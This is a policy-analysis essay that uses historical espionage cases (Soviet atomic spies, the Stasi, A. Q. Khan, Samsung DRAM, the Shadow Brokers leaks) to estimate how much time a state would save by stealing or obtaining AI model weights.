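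Kurchatov used the material to decide what to work on. It led him to add experiments on gas diffusion, one way of separating uranium, to a plan that had relied on centrifuges. He proposed promising ideas in seminars without saying where they came from, and his colleagues investigated them independently. In a letter to the party official Mikhail Pervukhin, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he wrote that espionage had provided important guidelines and made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases." The letter is strong evidence that the material was useful, although Kurchatov was writing to the government that had given it to him, and the quoted passage gives no estimate of the time saved.

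Soviet scientists also had to check what they received. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make his country waste money on a hopeless project. Even after the war, Kurchatov's deputy Yulii Khariton and his team checked everything in Fuchs's description, because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. Hall's independent account of the same design helped. The scientists had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, so they tested a copy of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki (Fortune, 2023) before any design of their own.

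Soviet leaders had known about the British plans since September 1941, but they did little with the secrets and the programme stayed small until the attack on Hiroshima. Stalin then told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." The CIA later estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project. The bombing had revealed what Ord considers one of the most important secrets, that an atomic bomb was possible at all, and censorship could not have hidden it.

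### Strict secrecy and undetected theft

The success of these spies supports the view that secrecy won't stop a determined state. Soviet spies got the bomb design out of the Manhattan Project at least twice, though Khosla and Andreessen both cited the project in 2024 as a standard of secrecy. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees.

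But the project's security had some avoidable weaknesses. Groves later said that it had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal employees. He was also anxious to keep Congress from learning about the cost. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and were hostile to each other. Many Western scientists also sympathised with communism and were willing to spy for the Soviet Union without pay, an advantage that few states have today. A modern AI laboratory faces less ideological espionage, but its employees may be easier to tempt with money.

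The case also shows how long a theft can stay hidden. Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, all active by 1945. The public learned about Fuchs and Greenglass in 1950 and about Hall in 1995. American investigators had identified Hall much earlier from decoded Soviet messages, but they let him go to avoid revealing that they could read them. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on the fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, whose role had remained hidden for 70 years.

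None of these four cases became public within about two years. If thefts of AI weights are similar, the lack of known thefts is weaker evidence that none has happened than it seems, and the chance of a theft becoming public within a couple of years may be at the bottom of the 10% to 50% range suggested earlier. But computer logs should make theft easier to detect than it was in 1945.

### How much time espionage saved

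David Holloway, whose 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb* draws on Soviet archives and interviews, gives the highest of the common estimates of the time espionage saved. He writes that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. Counting from the first Soviet test in August 1949, espionage would have saved between 16 and 40 months. His main reason is the skill of Soviet scientists, who had done advanced research on chain reactions before the war and later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

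These facts show that the Soviets could have built a bomb on their own, but not that they would have finished in 1951 rather than 1950 or 1954. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but gives it some weight because he had studied the programme thoroughly.

Most other estimates are slightly lower. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that some estimates were about two years. Rhodes also estimates two years. According to Ord, Rhodes's main reason is that the spies told Moscow about the plutonium route in March 1943, and without them Soviet scientists would have learned about it in August 1945.

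The Smyth Report came out in August 1945, so Rhodes is in effect comparing espionage with publication. The spies were 29 months faster, but the Soviet programme had only a few dozen people for most of that time and hardly any uranium, so it could not gain a full 29 months from the early information. Some of the time was still useful, because Kurchatov began designing a reactor in 1943.

American physicists openly published their discovery of neptunium, an element that turns into plutonium, so Soviet scientists could have learned part of the secret of the bomb from a journal. According to Ord, the Soviets noticed the article only three years later, after their spies had reported on plutonium. A rival may therefore not understand the importance of published research straight away.

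The time saved by espionage also overlaps with the time saved by the Smyth Report, so adding separate estimates of the two would overstate the total. The Soviets would have gained much more from the report if they hadn't had spies, and the spies would have been more valuable if the United States hadn't published it. The report could have saved years for a country without a spy network, even if it saved Kurchatov only a little time.

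The lowest estimate of the time that spying saved the Soviets is zero. Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that they spent so much effort checking and adapting the stolen material that it's an open question whether they saved any time, though he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty." *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right.

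Reducing uncertainty can also shorten the expected wait. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that without the spies there was a 50% chance of a test in August 1949, a 30% chance of one a year later and a 20% chance of one three years later. The most likely outcome would have been no delay, but the average delay would have been 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 years, or about 11 months. This example shows how Gordin can doubt that the spies changed the most likely date while others credit them with saving about a year.

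Even a year or two's delay in the Soviet bomb might have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. He had other reasons too, so a later bomb would not necessarily have prevented the Korean War, but it might have delayed the war.

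### Uranium and factories

The best argument for a low estimate is that Soviet scientists had to wait for uranium and plutonium whether or not they had the design. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. Ord puts the American and British share at about 90% of high-grade ore. Uranium later turned out to be fairly common, but few people had looked for it before the war, and the Soviets needed time to find and mine their own.

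Mines in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had produced about 125 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1946 and 460 tonnes by the end of 1947. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes, though that was for several bombs. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium started up in June 1948. Kurchatov thought it would have started about a year later without the uranium Soviet forces had found in Germany. If he was right, the captured uranium saved about as much time as some historians think all the spies did.

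The American design may have saved the Soviets less time. Their bomb designers got their own bureau in April 1946. Los Alamos took 28 months from its opening in March 1943 to the first test in July 1945. At that pace, the Soviet bureau would have been ready in August 1948, but the first plutonium metal wasn't available until the middle of 1949. The designers would then have waited most of a year for plutonium, so the American design wouldn't have brought the test forward.

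This calculation assumes that the Soviets would have known from the start that they needed implosion. The Smyth Report didn't mention it, and Los Alamos reorganised to work on it only in mid-1944, about a year before its test. Suppose that without spies the Soviets had discovered the need for implosion at the beginning of 1949, from the first plutonium out of their production reactor. If they had then needed one year, they would have tested at the beginning of 1950, four months later than they did, and if they had needed two, the delay would have been 16 months. They might also have discovered it earlier, because they had a small experimental reactor from December 1946. So the stolen design could have saved anything from no time to more than a year.

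Spies also helped the Soviets work around their uranium shortage. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simple gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Information about the plutonium route therefore weakened the West's control of uranium. Stolen or published methods can similarly weaken control of AI chips if they let a rival train a model with fewer of them.

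The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison, because the Soviets seem to have had little useful intelligence about it. According to The New York Review of Books, Fuchs reported early American ideas that turned out to be misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that partly used the same kind of reaction nine months later, and a design more like the American one in November 1955. That three-year lag was still a year shorter than the lag for the first atomic bomb, for which spies had supplied a complete design. By then the Soviets had reactors, uranium mines and experienced designers, which apparently did more to keep them close behind than stolen plans had.

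A reasonable estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in total, mostly because its scientists learned early about plutonium and implosion. It could have saved three years if they would have chosen badly without help. It could also have saved no time, but only if they would have made nearly all the right choices by themselves and had every other part of the bomb ready by the time the plutonium was.

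### What Americans expected before the test

The United States had a monopoly on the bomb and badly wanted to know how long it would last. The table below shows some of the forecasts Gordin collected. Where a forecaster didn't name a year, the date in the last column is the date of the forecast plus the predicted number of years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
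| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Vandenberg's first forecast was too early, but he soon changed his mind and expected the secret to last up to five years. The other forecasts were all too late. The CIA made its forecast less than a year before the test, and even its earliest date was too late. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come." He later admitted this was a bad guess.

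People with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories, knew about the secret uranium monopoly, and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them capable of solving the scientific problems.

Gordin writes that the uranium shortage and ruined industry held the Soviets back most, as Groves had predicted. But Groves did not predict how far Stalin would go to overcome these problems. Stalin used prisoners to mine uranium, took factories from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population.

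None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for espionage either. The physicists' date of 1951 is close to Holloway's estimate of when the Soviets would have succeeded without it, so their forecast may have been quite good for a world without spies. The match is only weak support for Holloway's estimate, because the forecasts varied so much that one was bound to fit.

American intelligence couldn't correct these errors because it had no agents in the Soviet Union. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of a book on nuclear intelligence, McDonnell describes Stalin's regime as "an immensely tough target." The forecasts were also vague. Some forecasters meant the time until the Soviets understood how to make a bomb, and others meant the time until a test or a usable stockpile. Many kept saying "five years" as the years passed, so the expected date kept getting later.

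Forecasts of how soon a rival will match an AI model can be wrong for similar reasons. A developer that knows how hard its own training run was may underestimate rivals that can learn from that run, and a government may spend far more than a company would. The estimates of four to eight months are more reliable in one respect, because they compare existing models that outsiders can test.

### A bomb design and a model file

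Even with a complete stolen description of the plutonium bomb and a published guide, the Soviets had to mine uranium, build reactors, extract plutonium and make each bomb. This took them four years after Hiroshima, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, which had taken about three and a half years, although the Soviets were working in a country devastated by war.

A file of model weights is more like a finished bomb that anyone can copy for free. An acquirer still needs chips to run the model, but doesn't have to repeat the training run, the step most like producing plutonium. Running stolen weights on ordinary tests also shows very quickly whether the model is any good, whereas Khariton's team had to recheck a bomb design piece by piece. Hidden tampering is still possible.

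The one to two years that spies saved the Soviets is therefore a poor guide to how much time a state would save by stealing or downloading weights. The Soviets spent most of their time producing materials that no spy could send them. A state that obtains weights has the comparable work already done, and can save nearly all the time it would otherwise have needed to build or copy the model.

The Soviet case is a better guide to publishing an AI model's methods without its weights. A rival would avoid some dead ends, as readers of the Smyth Report did, but would still have to do the expensive work itself. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stealing ideas helps most when progress depends on a few insights that are easy to pass on, and less when it depends mainly on scale. A state with plenty of chips but no good training method could gain a lot from a technical report, while a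 company as short of chips as DeepSeek would gain less.

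## Stolen industrial and military technology

By October 1945 Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed almost four years to test a copy. Nearly all of that time went into absorption, which here means turning the stolen plans into a working bomb. The longer absorption takes, the less time a theft saves. Suppose a company would need eight years to develop a new chip by itself. Stealing the plans saves it two years if absorption takes six years, and seven if absorption takes only one.

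### Know-how that files leave out

Absorption is slow partly because the people who developed a technology know things they never wrote down. A recipe can give the kneading time, but a baker also knows how the dough should feel. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes the usual definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it in a file and copy it. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so it spreads mainly when people work together.

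MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if the world stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, it would in a qualified sense have uninvented them. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent a good deal, even with the old documents. They based this on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. In *The Independent*, they recounted that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

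The United States has since had trouble repeating its own work. Around 1989 it stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads, and in the 2000s it needed more. Few records of the process existed, and most of the people who had run it were gone. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but took years to get a usable product. One reason was that nobody had known that an impurity in the original material was essential.

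However, missing know-how seems to delay imitators and raise their costs rather than stop them for good. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design an atomic bomb from public sources, and experts considered the design credible. The physicists didn't have to build it, though, and most tacit knowledge is needed for building. The effort to remake Fogbank also succeeded eventually.

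### What East Germany gained from its spies

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) is the best attempt to measure what stolen technology is worth to an economy. It uses the scientific and technical intelligence database of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, which survived the end of the regime by luck. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that 2,968 informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989. The analysis covers 1970 to 1989.

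Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". In their 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 branches of industry, then counted how much information arrived for each branch in each year. Computers and electronics had by far the most, with about 100,000 items.

They compared these counts with total factor productivity, or how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. For each branch, they checked whether more stolen information over three years, relative to the branch's output, was followed by a shrinking West German lead over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between branches and for events that affected all branches in the same year. They also allowed for the existing size of the lead and for the number of patents each side applied for, a rough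 measure of its own research.

In the draft, each extra item per million euros of output reduced the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 4.9 points on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the inflow was 1.4 items per million, so the gap narrowed by about 6.9 points (1.4 × 4.9) in a branch that received one standard deviation more than usual. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) gives the published figure as 7.3 percentage points.

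Glitz and Meyersson calculated from these results that, without industrial espionage, East German industry's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. According to the 2017 draft, West German industry was 2.89 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, so the East was at about 35% of the Western level. A 13.3% reduction in that ratio means the East would have been at about 30% without espionage.

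In the draft, productivity in an average East German branch rose by about 4.6% every three years. At that pace, the missing 13.3% amounts to a little over nine years of growth. This rough conversion suggests that without espionage, East German industry would have ended the 1980s about as productive as it was at the start of the decade. That is a very large effect, but it took two decades and thousands of informants to produce, and no single theft came close to it.

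Earlier versions of the study gave smaller estimates. In the June 2017 draft, the effect on relative productivity was about 6%, less than half the published figure, which would reduce the nine years above to about four. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of another version, reports that the gap would have been 9.5% bigger without spying. Espionage helped in every version, but the estimates of how much vary too widely to be precise.

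Most of the stolen information seems to have been useless. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded incoming information and rated only 2.8% of the graded items very valuable. In the draft, those items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the two-thirds graded as average had no effect that Glitz and Meyersson could detect. Oddly, items with the lowest grades also seemed to help, so either the evaluators sometimes misjudged them or the estimates for each grade are noisy.

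The effect also depended heavily on how far behind an industry was. The draft's estimated effect per item was about twelve times as large where the East was closest to the Western level as where it was furthest behind. Where it was furthest behind, the effect could have been zero. The likely explanation is that only engineers in a nearly up-to-date industry have the machines, suppliers and experience to use a stolen process.

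Electronics shows the limits of theft. The West's lead in electronics grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, even though the branch was the main target of espionage. The draft estimates that the lead would have reached 562% without spying. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several in 1988. East Germany presented its own chip that September, but it never reached large-scale production. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom OODA Loop quotes, calls the computing programme a fiasco and says that easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research. The draft supports her on the last point, because branches that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents.

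### Whether the spying caused the gains

All these findings rest on observational data from East Germany. If the Stasi spied most for industries that were about to catch up with the West anyway, the study would overstate how much espionage helped. It could also understate the effect, because when Western companies invent more, there is more to steal but the gap also widens, which would make espionage look less useful than it was.

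Glitz and Meyersson tried to deal with this in several ways. They made one estimate using only informants who were already active in 1970, since the Stasi could not have placed them to suit the plans of the 1980s. They made another using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both estimates showed larger effects than the main one. They also checked whether the information the Stasi collected predicted how 18 other countries performed relative to West Germany. Overall it didn't, as expected, since those countries never saw the material.

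These checks make coincidence unlikely, but the Stasi also obtained embargoed Western equipment, which could have raised output in the same industries by itself. The study accounts for recorded imports, but smuggled goods would rarely appear in those records. Some of the 13.3% may therefore be due to machines rather than information.

The result may not apply to every thief. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) points out that the Soviet Union often had trouble using what its industrial spies stole, and ended up in technical dead ends. East Germany may have had an easier time because it had a long-established industrial base and its spies shared a language with the people they stole from.

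### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Political scientists have long assumed that countries behind the leader can catch up cheaply by copying. Gilli and Gilli accept that globalisation and better communications help knowledge spread, but think that growing complexity has cancelled this out.

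They compare Germany's effort to match British battleships with China's effort to build a stealth fighter. When Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, it made every other battleship obsolete. Germany had its first comparable ship by October 1909, because a country with good shipyards, steelworks and gun makers could build one. A stealth fighter is harder to build because its shape, coatings, engines, sensors and millions of lines of software all affect each other, and a small fault in one can spoil the whole aircraft. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), their reply to critics in The Diplomat, notes that even an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure isn't good enough for a single-engine fighter. It also describes the engine trouble of the J-15, an older and simpler Chinese fighter.

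Theft doesn't solve these problems if the solutions are tacit. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." China did get a great deal that was written down. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal data on US military aircraft. The hackers claimed to have 630,000 files on the C-17 transport plane alone.

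One criticism is that stealth fighters are an extreme case. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley accepts the argument for very advanced systems but says that much of the technology whose spread worries people, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. Testimony from 2014 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* also gives theft a bigger role, attributing the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better factories combined with foreign technology, some of it bought and some stolen. On this account, China needed the factories to use the stolen designs, but the designs were very useful once it had the factories.

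The countries' different starting points also weaken the comparison. Germany in 1906 was one of the two or three leading industrial countries, whereas China in the 1990s, when it began work on its stealth fighter, was poor and had never built a good jet engine. China may have been slow because it started so far behind, rather than because modern weapons are so complex. The Stasi records, in which theft helped most where the thief was already close to catching up, fit this explanation at least as well as the one based on complexity.

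Chinese aircraft have improved a lot since the Gillis' article came out. The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, entered service in 2017, almost twelve years after the American F-22. Early J-20s used Russian engines, but China has since switched to its own. By 2025, outside estimates of the J-20 fleet ranged from about 200 to 300 aircraft, more than the 187 F-22s that the US Air Force received. China paraded a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in September 2025. Nobody outside the Chinese military can say how well these aircraft would do in combat, so the Gillis may still be right that they don't match the American originals. But the gap now looks more like a delay of ten or fifteen years than a permanent one. Nobody knows how much longer the delay would have been without stolen files.

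### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

At least one theft gave a country a weapon it might otherwise have lacked for a decade or more. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for an Amsterdam engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the uranium-235 that reactors and bombs need. In the autumn of 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan spent 16 days at Urenco's Dutch plant translating German reports on a new design. He offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister the same year, and in December 1975 he returned to Pakistan for good.

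Pakistan gave A. Q. Khan his own laboratory in 1976. The country enriched its first small quantity of uranium in 1978 and probably had enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan left Amsterdam. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Pakistan also wanted to make plutonium, but its reactor for this purpose didn't start until 1998. With the stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan got a bomb more than ten years sooner than it would have by relying on that reactor. This is an upper limit, because without the centrifuges Pakistan would have put more money and effort into the reactor and might well have finished it earlier.

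The theft worked so well partly because Khan had not only taken drawings but also seen the machines and talked to the people who made them. He also knew which European firms supplied the special steel, valves and electronics, and his laboratory ordered many of these parts from them. Pakistan could therefore buy some of the things that would have taken it longest to learn to make.

Khan and his associates later sold the technology, first to Iran, which received drawings and parts from 1987. North Korea and Libya became buyers in the 1990s, and Libya also got plans for a bomb. The trade became public after the United States and its allies seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

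The buyers had very different results. Libya spent about six years and a great deal of money without ever having a working plant, and gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran began to enrich uranium at Natanz in 2006, 19 years after its first purchase, though it had stopped and started several times and had to hide its work. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a long and admittedly incomplete list of what a nuclear programme needs, including chemists, specialists in electronics, processing plants and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Libya could buy centrifuges, but it had few of the people and organisations on that list.

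Khan's sales matter as much as his original theft to someone deciding whether to release a model. Thieves usually have reasons to keep stolen technology secret, but Khan's designs reached three more countries within about 25 years. Stolen weights would be far easier to pass on, because the seller would only have to copy a file and the buyer wouldn't have to build anything from it.

### Samsung's memory chips

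In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people with leaking Samsung's process for making DRAM, the working memory of computers, to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese competitor. The process makes chips with features less than 20 nanometres wide. TechSpot's *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology* reports that Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won, roughly $1.1 billion, on the process. *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025) reports that Samsung was the first company in the world to begin mass production, in February 2016.

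Prosecutors allege that CXMT hired a former Samsung executive that same year to run its technology development, and that he recruited other Korean engineers with high salaries. Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) describes how one researcher allegedly copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps before he left Samsung. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* reports that he copied them by hand, which the company's computer security couldn't detect. By contrast, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, uploaded his files, which left a record of every one. The claims about CXMT are charges, not court findings, but DIGITIMES reports that a former Samsung department head named Kim had already received a seven-year prison sentence for an earlier part of the leak.

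If the allegations are true, CXMT had the instructions and many of the people who knew how to follow them, but it still took years to reach production. Prosecutors say the stolen know-how led to mass production in 2023, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Indicts 10 Over Alleged Samsung DRAM Secrets Leaked*. That would be seven years after Samsung, longer than Samsung had needed to invent the process. CXMT itself announced 19-nanometre chips in 2019, so the delay may have been closer to three and a half years. Either way, copying the process takes time because a chip factory has to get hundreds of steps right in sequence, and the machines, chemicals and building are never quite the same as in the original.

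It is hard to say how much the leak sped up CXMT's success. The company had also lawfully acquired technical files from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hiring experienced engineers would have helped even if they had brought no documents. Prosecutors believe the leak also helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. If so, the leak slightly weakened the export controls that now slow Chinese AI developers.

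*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, about 80% of them for the benefit of China, and finds that the victims lose more than the thieves visibly gain. Within five years of a successful theft, the firm's revenue and research spending fell by about 40%. Firms where the attempt failed had no similar decline, which suggests that the theft was the cause. Yet Chinese exporters in the same industries did not gain market share. They may have gained sales inside China, which export figures don't cover, and Kao and Tadepalli consider the trade results less certain than those for firms. Chinese firms may also have been slow to put the stolen technology to use, which would explain the pattern too. Still, a theft can apparently do a company serious harm even if the thief never catches up with it.

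### Whether model weights need less absorption

The main reason to think model weights are different is that a copy runs exactly as the original does. Khan's laboratory had to turn drawings into thousands of machines, each of which could fail in its own way. CXMT had to repeat hundreds of steps in a new factory. AI engineers also use plenty of tacit knowledge to train a model, but nobody needs it to run the finished file.

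This also changes who gains most. In East Germany, the most backward industries gained the least from stolen information because they couldn't use it. With weights, the least advanced countries may gain the most, at least for everyday uses, because a country with no AI industry can rent chips and run a model it couldn't have built in ten years. Countries with first-rate laboratories gain less, since they would have had a similar model in a few months anyway.

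But little of what a developer's staff know about making better models can be learned from the weights. They know which mixtures of data work, how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, and which promising ideas failed. If the prosecutors are right, CXMT avoided a similar problem by hiring Samsung's engineers. A company that wants to overtake an AI developer would probably do better to hire its staff than to download its model.

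Some uses also need a lot of absorption, even though the model runs on the first day. A model that translates documents is useful almost at once, but one that guides a group of drones has to work with their sensors, radios and software, and somebody has to test the whole system until users can rely on it. Here the Gillis' argument applies almost fully, because the file contains only one part of a complex weapon. An air force that takes three years to build the rest gains nothing from having the weights before then, unless it needs them to design and test the other parts.

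Using a model may also become a way to improve it. A model that is good at programming can help its new owner to install it, adapt it and fix faults, and one that is good at AI research could help to train its successor. The file would then supply some of the know-how that only the developer's staff used to have, which a stolen centrifuge drawing could not do. How much difference this makes depends on how good such models are at research that nobody has written up.

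For now, it makes sense to estimate the time needed for absorption separately for each use. A few weeks is a reasonable estimate for a state or company that has the chips and wants to use a model for office work, translation or programming. Building a model into a weapon could well take a year or more. The cases of CXMT and the J-20 suggest that an acquirer with only the file would still need years to build the next, better model, though one that already had a strong laboratory would need less time.

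## Leaked hacking tools and leaked model weights

Leaks of hacking tools and model weights are the closest precedents for an open release. Anyone with a copy of a stolen program can run it, and once someone posts it online, a million people can have a copy the same day. CXMT, by contrast, needed years to make a stolen chip process work in its own factory.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a few hacking tools online and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It claimed the tools came from the Equation Group, security companies' name for the hackers of America's NSA. Over the next eight months it published more of the collection, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the American security company Symantec.

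In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers listed tools they had. On March 14 Microsoft released a security update that repaired serious flaws in Windows (*MS17-010*, 2017). The company usually credits whoever finds such flaws, but this time it named nobody. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) suggests that the NSA must have known a leak was possible. Microsoft said only that it may omit a credit for several reasons, such as a request from the finder.

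The Shadow Brokers published their last big batch of hacking tools on April 14 (CERT-EU, 2019). It included EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Anyone who had installed Microsoft's March update was already protected against EternalBlue.

Many people had not installed the patch. On May 12, four weeks after the publication, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread around the world. It locked the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reports that the attack hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. British hospitals were among the victims. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack* describes how Marcus Hutchins, a British programmer, ended the attack by triggering an off switch in the code.

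NotPetya followed in June. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that both attacks used tools from the leak and that each caused billions of dollars in damage. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, but that the attack also closed ports worldwide and cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million. NotPetya could also spread in other ways, so the leak doesn't account for all of the damage.

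The United States attributed WannaCry to North Korea in December 2017 and two months later joined Britain in attributing NotPetya to the Russian military. Russian officials have repeatedly denied involvement (eWeek, 2018).

North Korea thus needed at most four weeks to turn a published tool into a worldwide attack, while the Soviet Union needed almost four years to build a plutonium bomb from a full description. North Korea could work quickly because somebody else had done the difficult part, and the rest was ordinary programming.

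It is harder to say when North Korea would have had such a tool without the leak. Microsoft's update applied even to Windows Vista, which went on sale in January 2007, so some of the flaws had probably gone unrepaired for ten years. North Korea's hackers might have taken years to find them, or never found them. At the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), a reporter asked whether the attack would have been much harder without the published flaws. Thomas Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, didn't answer directly, but he later said that the attackers had put together a tool from several sources and "didn't entirely create" it themselves.

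The speed-up for Russia is even less certain. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, but Russian intelligence is a common suspect. If the suspicion is right, Russia had the tools before anyone could download them, so publication gave it no new capability.

### The Chinese group that didn't need the leak

In May 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had been using a version of one of the leaked tools since at least March 31, 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec doesn't name countries in such reports, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* notes that other researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security.

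Buckeye used the tool sparingly. Symantec's 17-month timeline lists targets only in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. The attackers apparently wanted to steal information, so they had reason to avoid attention. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that they had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing. Symantec can count only the attacks it saw, but Buckeye did nothing on the scale of WannaCry.

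Nobody knows how Buckeye got the tool. Symantec thinks the group may have reconstructed it from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack, and finds less support for a break-in at an NSA server or a leak by an insider. If the group did reconstruct it, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, much as a company exposes a closed model to distillation by selling access to it. Buckeye probably obtained only part of the NSA's collection, because its version of the tool differed from the one that leaked and it never used the NSA's software for managing the collection.

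This case supports the claim that secrecy doesn't stop determined states. The NSA is presumably much harder to steal from than an AI laboratory, yet a Chinese group still got one of its tools. The April 2017 publication didn't speed up China's acquisition of that tool, although China may have gained something from the rest of the collection.

Supporters of secrecy can cite the same dates. China had the tool for a year and used it against a handful of targets, whereas North Korea attacked computers in 150 countries four weeks after publication. The argument that rivals already have the tools apparently didn't apply to North Korea, and most of the visible damage came from countries that weren't known to have them beforehand.

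Publication also had a benefit that quiet copying didn't. Buckeye's attacks relied on two Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't know about in 2016. Tools in the Shadow Brokers' collection used one of them, and Microsoft repaired it in March 2017, just under a year after Buckeye's first known attack. The leaked tools didn't use the other flaw, which Symantec found and reported in September 2018 and Microsoft repaired in March 2019. If Microsoft made the first repair because it expected the leak, publication may have protected users from that flaw about two years sooner.

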